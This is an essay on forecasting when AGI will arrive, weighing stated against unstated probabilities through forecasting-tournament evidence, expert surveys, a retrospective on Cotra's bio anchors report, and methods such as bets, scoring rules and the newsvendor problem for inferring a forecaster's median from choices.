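A funder who needs a rough probability of early AGI can write it down or keep it as a hunch. Yudkowsky keeps his as a hunch, partly because he fears that any probabilities he stated would be worse than the intuitions behind them. Experiments can bear on this fear because it is a claim about how people think. However, most of the relevant experiments concern questions resolved within months, and none tests his fear exactly.

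### Karnofsky's ticket and the poker table

In *Bayesian Mindset*, by contrast, Holden Karnofsky suggests that people facing an important and unfamiliar decision say what they expect to observe, put a probability on it, and say how much they would value each outcome. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her report.

To find a probability, he imagines a ticket that pays $100 if fully self-driving cars are on the market by 2030. He would never pay $80 for it or sell it for $20, so his probability is between 20% and 80%, and 50% will do until he has done some research. He admits these numbers come from "pretty much pure intuition". But he thinks imagining how he would spend money brings out a different intuition from the one he uses in conversation, where he may give whatever answer feels good. If he is right, someone who writes down a number is still using intuition, but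 perhaps a better one.

Karnofsky expects explicit probabilities to improve arguments too. Two people who disagree about a policy can find out whether they predict different results or just want different things, and later check whose predictions were right. He thinks most people begin "horrifically overconfident" but can quickly become calibrated, meaning things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time.

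Karnofsky acknowledges drawbacks to his approach. A manager may feel sure that an unusual reporting structure will go wrong without being able to predict how, and people who insist on predictions tend to give that feeling too little weight. People also say "1%" or "10%" about things they consider almost impossible, because they don't know how to justify a lower number. A distribution over AGI dates could easily contain such numbers, especially for next year or for "never". Karnofsky also admits that his approach has "little evidence behind it and a thin track record".

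The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* replies to him that the coherence arguments concern agents who already know every way the world could turn out, and real people don't. A person at a poker table might not know the rules, what is in the deck, or even what a card game is. That person should ask what everyone is doing, rather than assign probabilities based on a confused picture of the game and then pick the best bet.

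Imitating an ideal Bayesian as closely as possible doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, and a person who tried to do so would never decide anything. Economists call the general problem the theory of the second best. When people can't meet one condition for an ideal result, getting closer to meeting the others may make the result worse.

One argument for writing down a distribution is that people have to act on some rough sense of the odds anyway, and can criticise it more easily once they have stated it. The Violet Hour accepts this for people who already have roughly the right possibilities in view. Forecasters of wars between countries seem to have them in view, because the causes of past wars are likely to recur and some of the forecasters have good track records. The Violet Hour doubts that AGI forecasters do, and prefers a detailed account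 of how AGI will come about to a distribution over dates.

This is good advice about what to work on first, but Ruth can't wait until she understands AI. She has to choose a project in January, and her choice depends on whether she thinks AGI is less than 46% likely by the end of 2031. The objection is stronger against a curve that runs to 2100, because she doesn't need most of it.

### What rounding costs

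Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro's government. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) open *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with this story and then measure how much vague language reduces accuracy.

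Friedman and colleagues used data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. In their sample, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers measured the average squared error of the original forecasts, then rounded the forecasts to imitate vaguer language and measured the error again.

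Rounding to two levels imitates phrases like "we judge that", which imply only that something is likely. Three levels imitate ratings of low, moderate and high confidence, so every forecast above 67% becomes 83%. Seven levels imitate a scale of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". The table shows how much rounding increased the error on an average question.

| Forecasters | Two levels | Three levels | Seven equal levels |
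|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31% | 12% | 2% |
| Untrained people working alone | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Trained people working in groups | 49% | 18% | 3% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 562% | 236% | 40% |

The superforecasters' figures are so large partly because their original errors were tiny. On the median question, they lost 142%, 55% and 10%.

Rounding can change decisions as well as scores. Ruth's old distribution gave AGI a 34% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, so she chose the five-year project. If she used only three levels (low, medium and high), her 34% would become 50%, and she would split her time instead. By her original numbers, that would lower her expected value by about 1.6 points. With seven levels, she would still choose the five-year project.

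Friedman and colleagues found no sign that education, numeracy or style of thinking made people better at giving precise forecasts, but practice, training and teamwork seemed to help. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that, in the same tournaments, less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6–11% compared with a control group. So people's first numerical forecasts are worse than they could be, but fairly easy to improve.

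This is strong evidence that people's judgements about politics contain finer distinctions than words like "likely" convey. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because everyone in the tournaments stated a number, and Friedman and colleagues compared those numbers with rounded versions of them. A test of his fear would have to measure whether people who state probabilities make better decisions than people who act on unstated ones.

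The forecasts were also short-range, made an average of 76 days before the question closed. Precision helped at every range within the tournaments, but Friedman and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about forecasts that look several years ahead. For forecasters as a whole, rounding probabilities that were below 14% or above 86% made accuracy worse on average but slightly better on the median question. Superforecasters, by contrast, lost more accuracy from rounding at these extremes than anywhere else. So an exact figure such as a 2% chance of AGI next year probably deserves more weight from someone with an excellent record than from most forecasters.

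Numerical forecasts of AI have done reasonably well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was mostly right about benchmarks related to AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. These forecasters were not typical, since half of them expected human-level AI by 2030.

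Other groups have expected slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three well-known AI benchmarks. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

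### Ranges, anchors and reasons

Psychologists have known for decades that people give ranges that are too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students questions with known answers, and for each one requested a range that should have had a 98% chance of containing the true answer. More than 40% of the ranges didn't contain it, and feedback only about halved the misses. Ruth should therefore suspect that her own range of dates is too narrow, particularly as nobody can give her feedback on when AGI will arrive.

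This isn't a reason to leave forecasts unwritten, though. The students' mistakes came to light because they had written down their ranges. Someone who doesn't write down a range may be just as overconfident, and will find it much easier to believe afterwards that it included the true answer.

Anchoring is a more serious problem. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Hearing "2027" or "2050" would presumably influence people's AI forecasts too, and a number that Ruth has written down could influence her later forecasts in the same way. Yudkowsky might avoid anchoring other people by keeping his number to himself, but the many dates he has heard from them could still anchor him.

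How people are asked to state a small probability can greatly change their answer. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the institute once asked people for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as lightning strikes, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The example odds probably served as anchors. Neither number seems to be a belief that people held before they were asked.

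In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found an effect closer to the one Yudkowsky feared. They had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with those of expert tasters, but the correlation was only 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine found something similar for predictions in 1999. They asked self-described basketball experts to predict upcoming games, and those who analysed their reasons picked fewer winners.

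So explaining a judgement can make it worse. But the basketball fans who didn't analyse their reasons also stated their predictions, which suggests that the analysis, rather than stating a prediction, caused the harm. Ruth could avoid this by writing down her median quickly and justifying it later, if at all. The fans had watched a lot of basketball and the students had eaten jam for years, but nobody has seen AGI arrive, so an intuition about its date is based on much less experience, and Ruth has less to lose by analysing hers.

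### One event, two questions

Yudkowsky's fear that words will spoil an intuition assumes that the intuition exists. Surveys of AI researchers give some idea of whether people have a settled distribution at all. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, has run the largest of these. According to its *FAQ*, there have been four editions, the latest in 2024. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats the 2023 edition as the most recent large expert survey, because the 2024 results had not come out.

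*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025, reports the 2023 edition of the survey, in which 2,778 researchers answered questions about AI's future. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others answered the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

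An occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap therefore looks like an effect of the wording. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may have made full automation seem further off.

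The form of the question also affected the forecast. Half of the participants named the year by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For all tasks, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. Grace and colleagues assigned the forms at random, so neither group had better reason to expect AI soon. The set periods have produced later forecasts in every edition since 2016. Perhaps the 50-year option made distant dates seem more reasonable, as the wheel did with high percentages.

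| What researchers had to forecast in 2023 | Date at which the forecast reached 50% |
|---|---|
| All tasks, naming a year for each probability | About 2040 |
| All tasks, naming a probability for each period | About 2057 |
| All tasks, both forms combined | 2047 |
| All occupations, both forms combined | 2116 |

The answers do carry information. The 50% date for all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 edition and 2060 in the 2022 edition, even though different groups of people answered six years apart. It then moved thirteen years earlier in one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers seem to have beliefs that respond to evidence, but those beliefs don't determine a median to within ten or twenty years. This fits a range of medians, like the one Ruth had when her credences were imprecise, at least as well as it fits a single hidden distribution. The evidence is only about groups,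 though. Each participant saw one form of the question throughout, so we can't tell how far a particular researcher's answers would have moved under another form.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests combining the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting a range, from 2048 to 2103, instead of a median. This is more honest than choosing whichever question gives the more striking date. But a planner given that range could easily forget that there is substantial probability before 2048.

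A more recent survey shows how readers can mistake one median for another. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel whether, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that can beat a professional in the top 10% at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median probability of 80% that this will happen, and a median date of 2050 *if* it does.

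Many readers will remember only the 2050. But half of 80% is 40%, so the answers imply that AGI will probably not have arrived by 2050. The experts gave 2065 as the date by which it would be 75% likely, again assuming that it happens before 2100. If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall median is about 2057. (This is only approximate, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

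These problems are only a weak reason to leave a distribution unstated. People's choices also depend on wording (shoppers will cross town to save $10 on groceries but not on a computer), so an unstated distribution is probably no steadier than a stated one. Writing the numbers down at least lets people notice the problem. Ruth can estimate the year by which AGI is 50% likely, and on another day estimate the probability that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. If her first answer is 2035 and her later answers imply a median of 2045, she has learned that her median is vague and which dates she needs to think harder about.

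### Cotra's report after six years

Cotra's 2020 report is a good test of what an explicit distribution can do, because she wrote down so much. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reviewed the report in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks her median, in the early 2050s, is no longer plausible. Most of the current forecasts he considers serious range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

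She got a surprising amount right. She expected AI to improve mainly because companies would spend more on computing power, and they did. She was close on how fast their spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper. Many critics found her guesses about how much computation AGI would need absurd, but those guesses didn't matter much, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast.

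The parameter Cotra got wrong was algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers find ways to train equally good AI with less computation. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%, which means it roughly tripled every year. Her main source was a 2020 study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Later research showed that progress is much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easier ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

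Cotra had also adjusted the figure in the wrong direction. A halving every 16 months is an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She lowered that rate because researchers could work directly on a simple benchmark, but not on AI that would transform the world. She warned that readers might want to adjust the other way. This is a little like the basketball experiment, because a sensible argument made the number worse, but her unadjusted figure would also have been much too low.

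Effective computing power combines the amount of computation with how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas it actually grew 10.7-fold. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in her model as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At constant growth, the time to cover that distance would be:

| Assumptions | Yearly growth | Time to grow a trillion-fold |
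|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
| Cotra's, with algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 years |
| All growth rates corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

Her real model was more complicated, but the table shows why one bad parameter mattered so much. In 2025 John Crox put the corrected growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, and its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

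Nobody can yet say that 2030 is correct. AGI has not arrived by most definitions, and the forecasters who agree with the corrected model have seen the same data on AI progress, so their agreement is not independent evidence. If AGI comes in 2050, Cotra's report will look much better and the corrections much worse. Her growth rates will still have been wrong, because they differ from the rates people have since measured.

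The explicit form did help others find the error. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this as a reason for doubt, though mostly to support a different objection, that the model depended on computing getting cheaper indefinitely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single numbers for important growth rates instead of distributions. Crox could then replace the wrong figures and recalculate the date.

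But this took years, and in the meantime the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Anyone who relied on its distribution would have been badly unprepared for AI arriving that early. Cotra had supplied tools for changing her assumptions, but readers still had to know which assumption to change.

Yudkowsky's forecast looks better than Cotra's on timing and worse on mechanism. He expected AGI before 2050 partly because he thought that if existing methods were going to take that long, somebody would probably discover better ones first. By the time of Alexander's review, no such discovery had overturned the trends, and existing methods had improved faster than Cotra had assumed. Alexander counts the general argument as a success because it allowed for either route to an early date. But "well before 2050" is much easier to get right than a full distribution,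 and a single case can't show that unstated intuitions are usually better.

Alexander concludes that people should use such forecasts as small pieces of evidence in a situation where they know very little. He criticises those who saw that Cotra's model might be wrong and therefore assumed that nothing unusual would happen soon. The model was wrong, and most forecasters now think the mistake made AGI look further away than it is.

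The Violet Hour essay doubted that Cotra's whole picture of AI progress was good enough to support a forecast. So far the picture has held up better than her numbers. The essay still seems right that readers most need a forecaster's assumptions. Critics found the bad parameter because Cotra had published hers, and her distribution over dates would have been little help without them. Someone who refuses to name a year can still publish assumptions. If these include rates of progress and how much progress AGI requires, other people can work out roughly what date they imply.

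## How can a median be calculated from choices?

Ruth, the invented forecaster, has a median of 2035. Even if she had never written down her distribution, an observer could find her median exactly by offering her the right kind of bets. An observer who only saw her accept or refuse a long project would usually learn much less.

The calculations assume that Ruth maximises expected utility, that a prize is worth as much to her after AGI as before it, and that the observer knows roughly what she stands to gain and lose. These assumptions often fail for AGI, but they make the arithmetic easier to follow.

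### Betting on AGI or on a coin

An observer offers Ruth a choice between two tickets for the same prize. One wins if AGI arrives by the end of year t, and the other wins if a fair coin lands heads. She prefers the coin ticket when F(t) is below 0.5 and the AGI ticket when it is above. The observer changes t until she doesn't mind which ticket she gets, and that date is her median.

She takes the coin for 2030 and 2034, because F(2030) is 0.30 and F(2034) is 0.46. She is indifferent for 2035, and she takes the AGI ticket for 2036 and 2040, because F(2036) is 0.52 and F(2040) is 0.62.

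Ramsey had a method that doesn't even need the coin. Take any two outcomes, one worth u to Ruth and the other worth v. The first bet gives her u if AGI arrives by t and v otherwise, and the second gives her v if AGI arrives by t and u otherwise. If p is her probability of AGI by t, the first bet is better than the second by

[pu + (1 − p)v] − [pv + (1 − p)u] = (2p − 1)(u − v).

As long as u and v differ, this is zero only when p = 0.5. The observer doesn't need to know how much she values either outcome, only that she isn't indifferent between them. However, Ramsey required the event to be "ethically neutral", meaning roughly that the person doesn't care about it for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* include this condition in their formal version. It is hard to meet when the event is AGI.

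Asking for a price, as de Finetti did, is less reliable. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of economists' methods for finding out what people believe, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) point out that a price reveals a probability only if the person is risk neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff. Most people in experiments are more cautious. Suppose Ruth's utility from winnings is the square root of the number of dollars. A 50% chance of $100 then gives her an expected utility of 5, the same as $25 for certain, so she would sell a $100 ticket on AGI by 2035 for $25. An observer who read her prices as probabilities would conclude that F(2035) = 0.25. The ticket she would sell for $50 has a date of about 2050, so this observer would put her median fifteen years too late. Comparing tickets with a coin flip would still give 2035, because the ticket and the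 coin flip pay the same prize and only the chance of winning affects her choice.

Ruth might answer carelessly, or lie. To discourage this, an experimenter can give her a list with one row for each year and have her choose between the coin and the AGI ticket in every row. The experimenter then picks a row at random and gives her whichever she chose. If she pretended her median was 2030, she would choose the AGI ticket in the row for 2032. If that row were picked, she would have a 38% chance of the prize instead of 50%. Schlag and colleagues trace a closely related method to Ducharme and Donnell in 1973. In that version, the event stays the same and the odds of the rival lottery change.

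The same approach can find other quantiles. If the rival ticket wins on 3 balls out of 10, Ruth is indifferent at 2030. If it wins on 19 balls out of 20, she prefers it no matter how late the date is, because she gives AGI only a 90% chance of ever arriving.

Answers near fifty-fifty may be imprecise. Schlag and colleagues describe an experiment by Offerman and others in which people reported probabilities for throws of two ten-sided dice, and many answered 0.5 for a range of different chances. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" about 2035 might also say it about 2032 and 2040, so it helps to approach the median from both sides and note where the person starts and stops being sure.

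If Ruth's credences were imprecise, with medians from 2031 to 2050, she would have no preference between betting on the coin and betting on AGI arriving by any date in between. The observer could tell this apart from indifference by adding a dollar to the coin's prize. At an ordinary median the extra dollar would make her prefer the coin, but in the middle of her range she would still have no preference.

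### Fines for naming the wrong date

Another way to find Ruth's median is to have her name a date and fine her $1 for every year between that date and AGI's arrival, in either direction. She will pay least on average if she names her median.

To see why, suppose she has named date d and is thinking of moving it slightly later, by h years. If AGI arrives before d, which has probability F(d), the move raises her fine by h dollars. If AGI arrives after d, with probability 1 − F(d), the move lowers it by h dollars. (If h is small enough, she can ignore the chance that AGI arrives in between.) Her expected fine therefore changes by

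h × [F(d) − (1 − F(d))] = h × [2F(d) − 1].

This is negative while F(d) is below 0.5 and positive once it is above, so she should keep moving the date later until she reaches her median and then stop. If she names another date, her expected fine rises as follows:

| Date Ruth names (end of year) | Extra expected fine, compared with naming 2035 |
|---|---|
| 2028 | $2.10 |
| 2030 | $1.00 |
| 2035 | $0 |
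| 2040 | $0.60 |
| 2044 | $1.70 |

If AGI might never arrive, every date has an infinite expected fine, because the fine grows for ever in the futures without AGI. The simplest solution is to count "never", and every arrival after 2100, as 2100. This changes none of the numbers in the table, since all that matters about those futures is that AGI has not arrived by the dates she is comparing. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows more generally that naming the median is still optimal when the fine uses any rescaling of the dates that keeps them in order.

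If the fine were the *square* of the error, Ruth would do best to name her mean instead of her median, and her mean would depend heavily on the date used to represent the far future.

Gneiting warns that people often judge forecasts by a penalty that doesn't match what the forecaster was trying to report. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew how the price was generated and always forecast its true mean. The "pessimist" gave the same very low number every day. The pessimist's average absolute error was 0.96, slightly lower than the statistician's 0.97. A third forecaster had the same knowledge as the statistician but adapted to the penalty by forecasting the median, and had an error of 0.86.

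People who ask "When do you expect AGI?" don't usually specify a penalty for error, so one person may answer with a median and another with a mean or a mode. Partly for this reason, readers of *AI 2027* mistook a modal year for a median.

If the fines are unequal, the best date to name is a different quantile. Suppose Ruth pays $7 for each year that her date is too late and $3 for each year that it is too early. Moving the date later by h now changes her expected fine by h × [7F(d) − 3(1 − F(d))], which is zero when F(d) = 3/10. She should therefore name 2030, her 30th percentile. According to Gneiting, this result goes back at least to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961. Eyting and Schmidt (2021) use it to recover a whole distribution by having people name several dates or amounts, each under a different pair of penalties. In their laboratory experiment, this was faster than asking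 for the probability of each of several intervals, and participants found it easier.

Fines in dollars have the same weakness as prices, because a cautious person will change their answer to avoid a large loss. The usual remedy is to use lottery tickets instead of dollars. Ruth could start with all 100 tickets for a single prize and lose one for each year of error. Whatever her attitude to risk, she wants the best chance of the prize, so she names the date that minimises her expected error.

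Statisticians call a formula like this a scoring rule. A rule is *proper* if people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Savage wrote a paper on such rules in 1971 and thought people might use them to discover their own opinions. Sono quotes him at length in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006), a Japanese commentary on the paper's last section. Savage calls vagueness "a major obstacle" to finding one's own probabilities. He says people who have experimented with proper scoring rules generally feel that practice helps them overcome it, but admits this would be hard to test. He would probably have encouraged Yudkowsky to practise stating his median rather than leave it unspoken.

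### Choosing when to be ready

Few people will ever be fined for naming the wrong year, but Savage pointed out that ordinary business decisions can reveal opinions as a scoring rule does. A geologist who buys shares in an oil well that a company is about to drill expresses an opinion about how much oil is there, without stating a probability. Savage showed that every proper scoring rule is equivalent to a share in some real or imaginary business. In an earlier article, *サヴェジ，レオナルドジミィ，による1961年の講義における個人的確率について* (園, 1994), Sono quotes a lecture in which Savage said that personal probabilities are no more mysterious than the price someone would pay for a steak. Savage said we buy and sell at such prices every day, partly in markets and partly "implicitly in our behavior".

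Suppose Ruth is setting up a retraining scheme for workers who will lose their jobs to AGI, and must choose the date d on which it will be ready. Each year the scheme stands idle before AGI arrives costs E, and each year workers go without it after AGI arrives costs L.

If she puts off the date by a short time h, she saves h × E if AGI arrives after d and loses h × L if it arrives before. Her expected cost changes by

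h × [L × F(d) − E × (1 − F(d))].

At the best date this is zero, so L × F(d) = E × (1 − F(d)), and therefore

**F(d) = E / (E + L).**

Before that date, delay lowers her expected cost, and after it delay raises the cost, so this is a minimum. (As with the fines, she has to stop counting idle years at some distant date in case AGI never comes.)

Researchers in operations management call this the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor buys papers for $5 and sells them for $7, doesn't know how many customers will come, and can't sell yesterday's papers. Each unsold paper loses $5, and each missed sale loses $2 of profit. The vendor should stock enough papers that the chance of meeting all demand is 2/(2 + 5), or about 29%. Because an unsold paper loses more than a missed sale, the vendor should expect to run out on most days. Ruth's problem is the same, with years of delay in place of papers.

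Her best date depends heavily on the two costs:

| Cost of a late year, compared with an early one | F(d) at the best date | Ruth's best date |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.67 | Early 2046 |
| Equal | 0.50 | End of 2035 |
| Twice | 0.33 | Late 2031 |
| Four times | 0.20 | August 2029 |
| Nine times | 0.10 | April 2028 |

Ruth's beliefs are the same in every row, but her preparation date matches her median only when the costs are equal. Someone who saw her preparing for 2028 and took that as her forecast would be wrong by more than seven years.

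Suppose a colleague, for whom each late year costs four times as much as an early one, plans to be ready at the end of 2030. The colleague's F(2030) is then 0.20. This is below 0.5, so the colleague's median must be later than 2030, but the choice doesn't show how much later. If the chance of AGI in each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, is always the same, the median is in 2039. If the colleague's distribution has the same shape as Ruth's but is more stretched out, the median is in 2040. If the colleague thinks that AGI will either come very soon or take at least a century, the median could be well after 2100.

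Toby Ord's published figures give some idea of how large the error from guessing the distribution's shape might be. In his Forethought essay, he gives a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. With a constant yearly chance, that would imply a median of about 2041, but his stated median is 2038. Three years is a fairly small error for such a crude method, though one forecaster is too few to test it properly.

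An observer can sometimes put a limit on the median without knowing the exact values of L and E. If they know only that Ruth's colleague considers a year of being late worse than a year of being early, then L is greater than E, F(d) is below 0.5, and the median is later than the preparation date. This applies to a lot of real preparation for AGI. People who think being late would be much worse than being early should aim to be ready well before their median, so the date they are working towards is a lower limit on it.

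The formula works only if costs grow steadily with time. If being a day late were as bad as being ten years late, the best date would depend on how likely AGI was to arrive soon after each date Ruth considered, and it wouldn't be a fixed quantile.

### Accepting or refusing a project

Most decisions are between discrete options rather than dates in a continuous range. For example, a person either starts a degree or doesn't, and an observer sees only that choice.

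Suppose a project takes n years and is worth B if Ruth finishes it before AGI arrives, and nothing otherwise. She could instead have something worth A for certain. As with Ord's long projects, the choice depends on how much more the project is worth than the alternative. If F(n) is the chance of AGI within n years and she chooses the project, then

F(n) ≤ 1 − A/B.

If she refuses, F(n) must be at least 1 − A/B. (At exactly that value she would be indifferent.) Either way, the observer learns only which side of the threshold her probability is on.

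A single choice can reveal little about a person's forecast. Ord, for example, makes a case for writing another book, which would need five years to have an effect. Suppose the book would be worth ten times as much as his best alternative if it had time to take effect. Then writing it is the better choice whenever F(5), the probability that AI arrives within five years, is below 0.9. An observer who saw him start writing could conclude only that he thought this probability was no more than 90%.

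This would be true of someone with extremely short timelines. A writer who put F(5) at 0.89 and assumed a constant chance of AGI arriving at any moment would have a median only 19 months away and should still write the book. If the book were worth 1.3 times as much as the alternative, writing it would show that F(5) was at most 0.23. Ord, whose F(5) is 0.20, would still write it, and this time the observer would learn that his median was more than five years away.

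The threshold is 0.5 when the project is worth exactly twice as much as the sure option. This gives a simple rule for medians:

- Someone who *accepts* a project worth less than twice the sure option must have a median later than the project's end.
- Someone who *refuses* a project worth more than twice the sure option must have a median earlier than the project's end.
- Accepting a project worth much more than twice the sure option, or refusing one worth much less, puts no limit on the median.

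People's choices are informative when they accept long projects for modest rewards or turn them down despite large ones. Pursuing a very valuable long-term project is poor evidence that someone expects AGI to be far off.

A refusal can mislead an observer if the person hasn't calculated whether the option was worthwhile. After publishing *The Precipice*, Ord thought there wasn't time to write another book before the critical moment, but he now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. If a second book was worth ten times as much as his alternative, an observer would have inferred from his refusal that he thought AI had at least a 90% chance of arriving within five years, which he presumably never did.

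Savage's 1971 paper explains in general terms why single choices reveal so little. When many different beliefs would lead to the same act, the person has no incentive to distinguish between them, and Savage calls the corresponding scoring rule only "weakly proper". For example, every value of F(5) from 0 to 0.9 leads to the same decision about a book worth ten times the alternative. With a preparation date, even a small change in belief changes the best choice, so Ruth's date reveals as much as her yes-or-no answers about every possible delay would.

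### Combining several choices

Since F(t) can't fall as t increases, several choices can together limit the median more tightly than any one of them. Suppose the observer knows nothing about Ruth's distribution, but sees her make these decisions in January 2027:

| Project's length and end date | Worth, compared with the sure option | Ruth's decision | What it shows | Limit on her median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
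| 4 years, end of 2030 | 1.5 times | Accepts | F(2030) is at most 0.33 | After 2030 |
| 8 years, end of 2034 | 1.9 times | Accepts | F(2034) is at most 0.47 | After 2034 |
| 10 years, end of 2036 | 3 times | Accepts | F(2036) is at most 0.67 | None |
| 14 years, end of 2040 | 2.5 times | Refuses | F(2040) is at least 0.60 | Before the end of 2040 |
| 20 years, end of 2046 | 3 times | Refuses | F(2046) is at least 0.67 | Before the end of 2046 |

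The latest lower limit is the end of 2034 and the earliest upper limit is the end of 2040, so her median must be between them. The other three decisions don't narrow this interval, although the ten-year project rules out some distributions, such as one with an 80% chance of AGI by 2036.

To narrow the interval further, the observer should look for projects that end inside it and are worth about twice the sure option. If Ruth refused one that ended in 2037 and was worth exactly twice as much, her median could be no later than 2037. Accepting such a project means betting that AGI is less likely to arrive before it ends than a coin is to land heads. With enough of these projects, an observer could find her median as precisely as with the tickets.

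Observers seldom know exactly what a project is worth to someone. Schlag and colleagues suggest handling this by working out every belief that could have led to the choice under some utility function the person might have. Suppose the observer knows only that the eight-year project was worth between 1.7 and 2.2 times the sure option. At 2.2 times, Ruth might have accepted it with F(2034) as high as 0.54, so her choice no longer shows that her median is after 2034. The lower limit on her median goes back to 2030, and the interval grows from six years to ten.

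Sometimes the limits contradict each other, so no distribution fits all the choices and there is no possible median. Suppose the person who cashes in a pension because AGI is near also begins a fifteen-year training because it is far off. The pension would be worth 2.5 times as much if they left it until the end of 2036, but nothing if AGI arrived first. Cashing it in therefore implies that F(2036) is at least 0.60, which puts the median before the end of 2036. The training ends in 2041 and is worth 1.5 times the alternative, but also nothing if AGI arrives first. Starting it implies that F(2041) is at most 0.33, which puts the median after 2041.

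This could be the self-defeating incoherence that Yudkowsky had in mind, but there are also more innocent explanations. The person may have changed their mind between the two decisions, as forecasters at the AI Futures Project have done within a few months. They may have imprecise credences and have used a different distribution for each choice. Or the observer may have misjudged how much they valued the pension and the training.

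The observer can test the last explanation by calculating how large the error would have to be. If the pension was actually worth 1.9 times as much and the training 2.1 times, both choices fit someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and very little chance of arriving in the following five years. Errors of that size are easy to make, especially when estimating how much someone will enjoy a career, so the observer should doubt their own figures before concluding that the person is incoherent. If the pension had been worth ten times as much and the training only 1.1 times, the contradiction would be much harder to attribute to such errors.

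Similar contradictions turn up in laboratories, where some people who work through a list of bets switch back and forth between the two columns instead of switching once. Schlag and colleagues mention an experiment whose designers excluded such participants. Someone who wants to know one particular person's median can't exclude that person, so unless they find a mistake in the values or a change of mind, they have to accept that the choices don't determine a median.

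## When do choices point to the wrong median?

An observer who calculates Ruth's median from her choices has to assume something about what she values. The calculations so far assumed that a prize is worth as much to her after AGI as before it. If that is false, her choices can fit the wrong median perfectly, and observing more choices of the same kind won't reveal the mistake.

### A belief of 50% that looks like 20%

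Suppose Ruth still gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, but expects a dollar to be worth only a quarter as much to her if it does. She can buy a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by then, and she will pay for it at the end of 2035. The most she should pay is 20 cents. If AGI arrives, she gains 80 cents at a quarter of their usual value. If it doesn't, she loses 20 cents at full value. Her expected gain and loss are then equal:

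0.50 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10.

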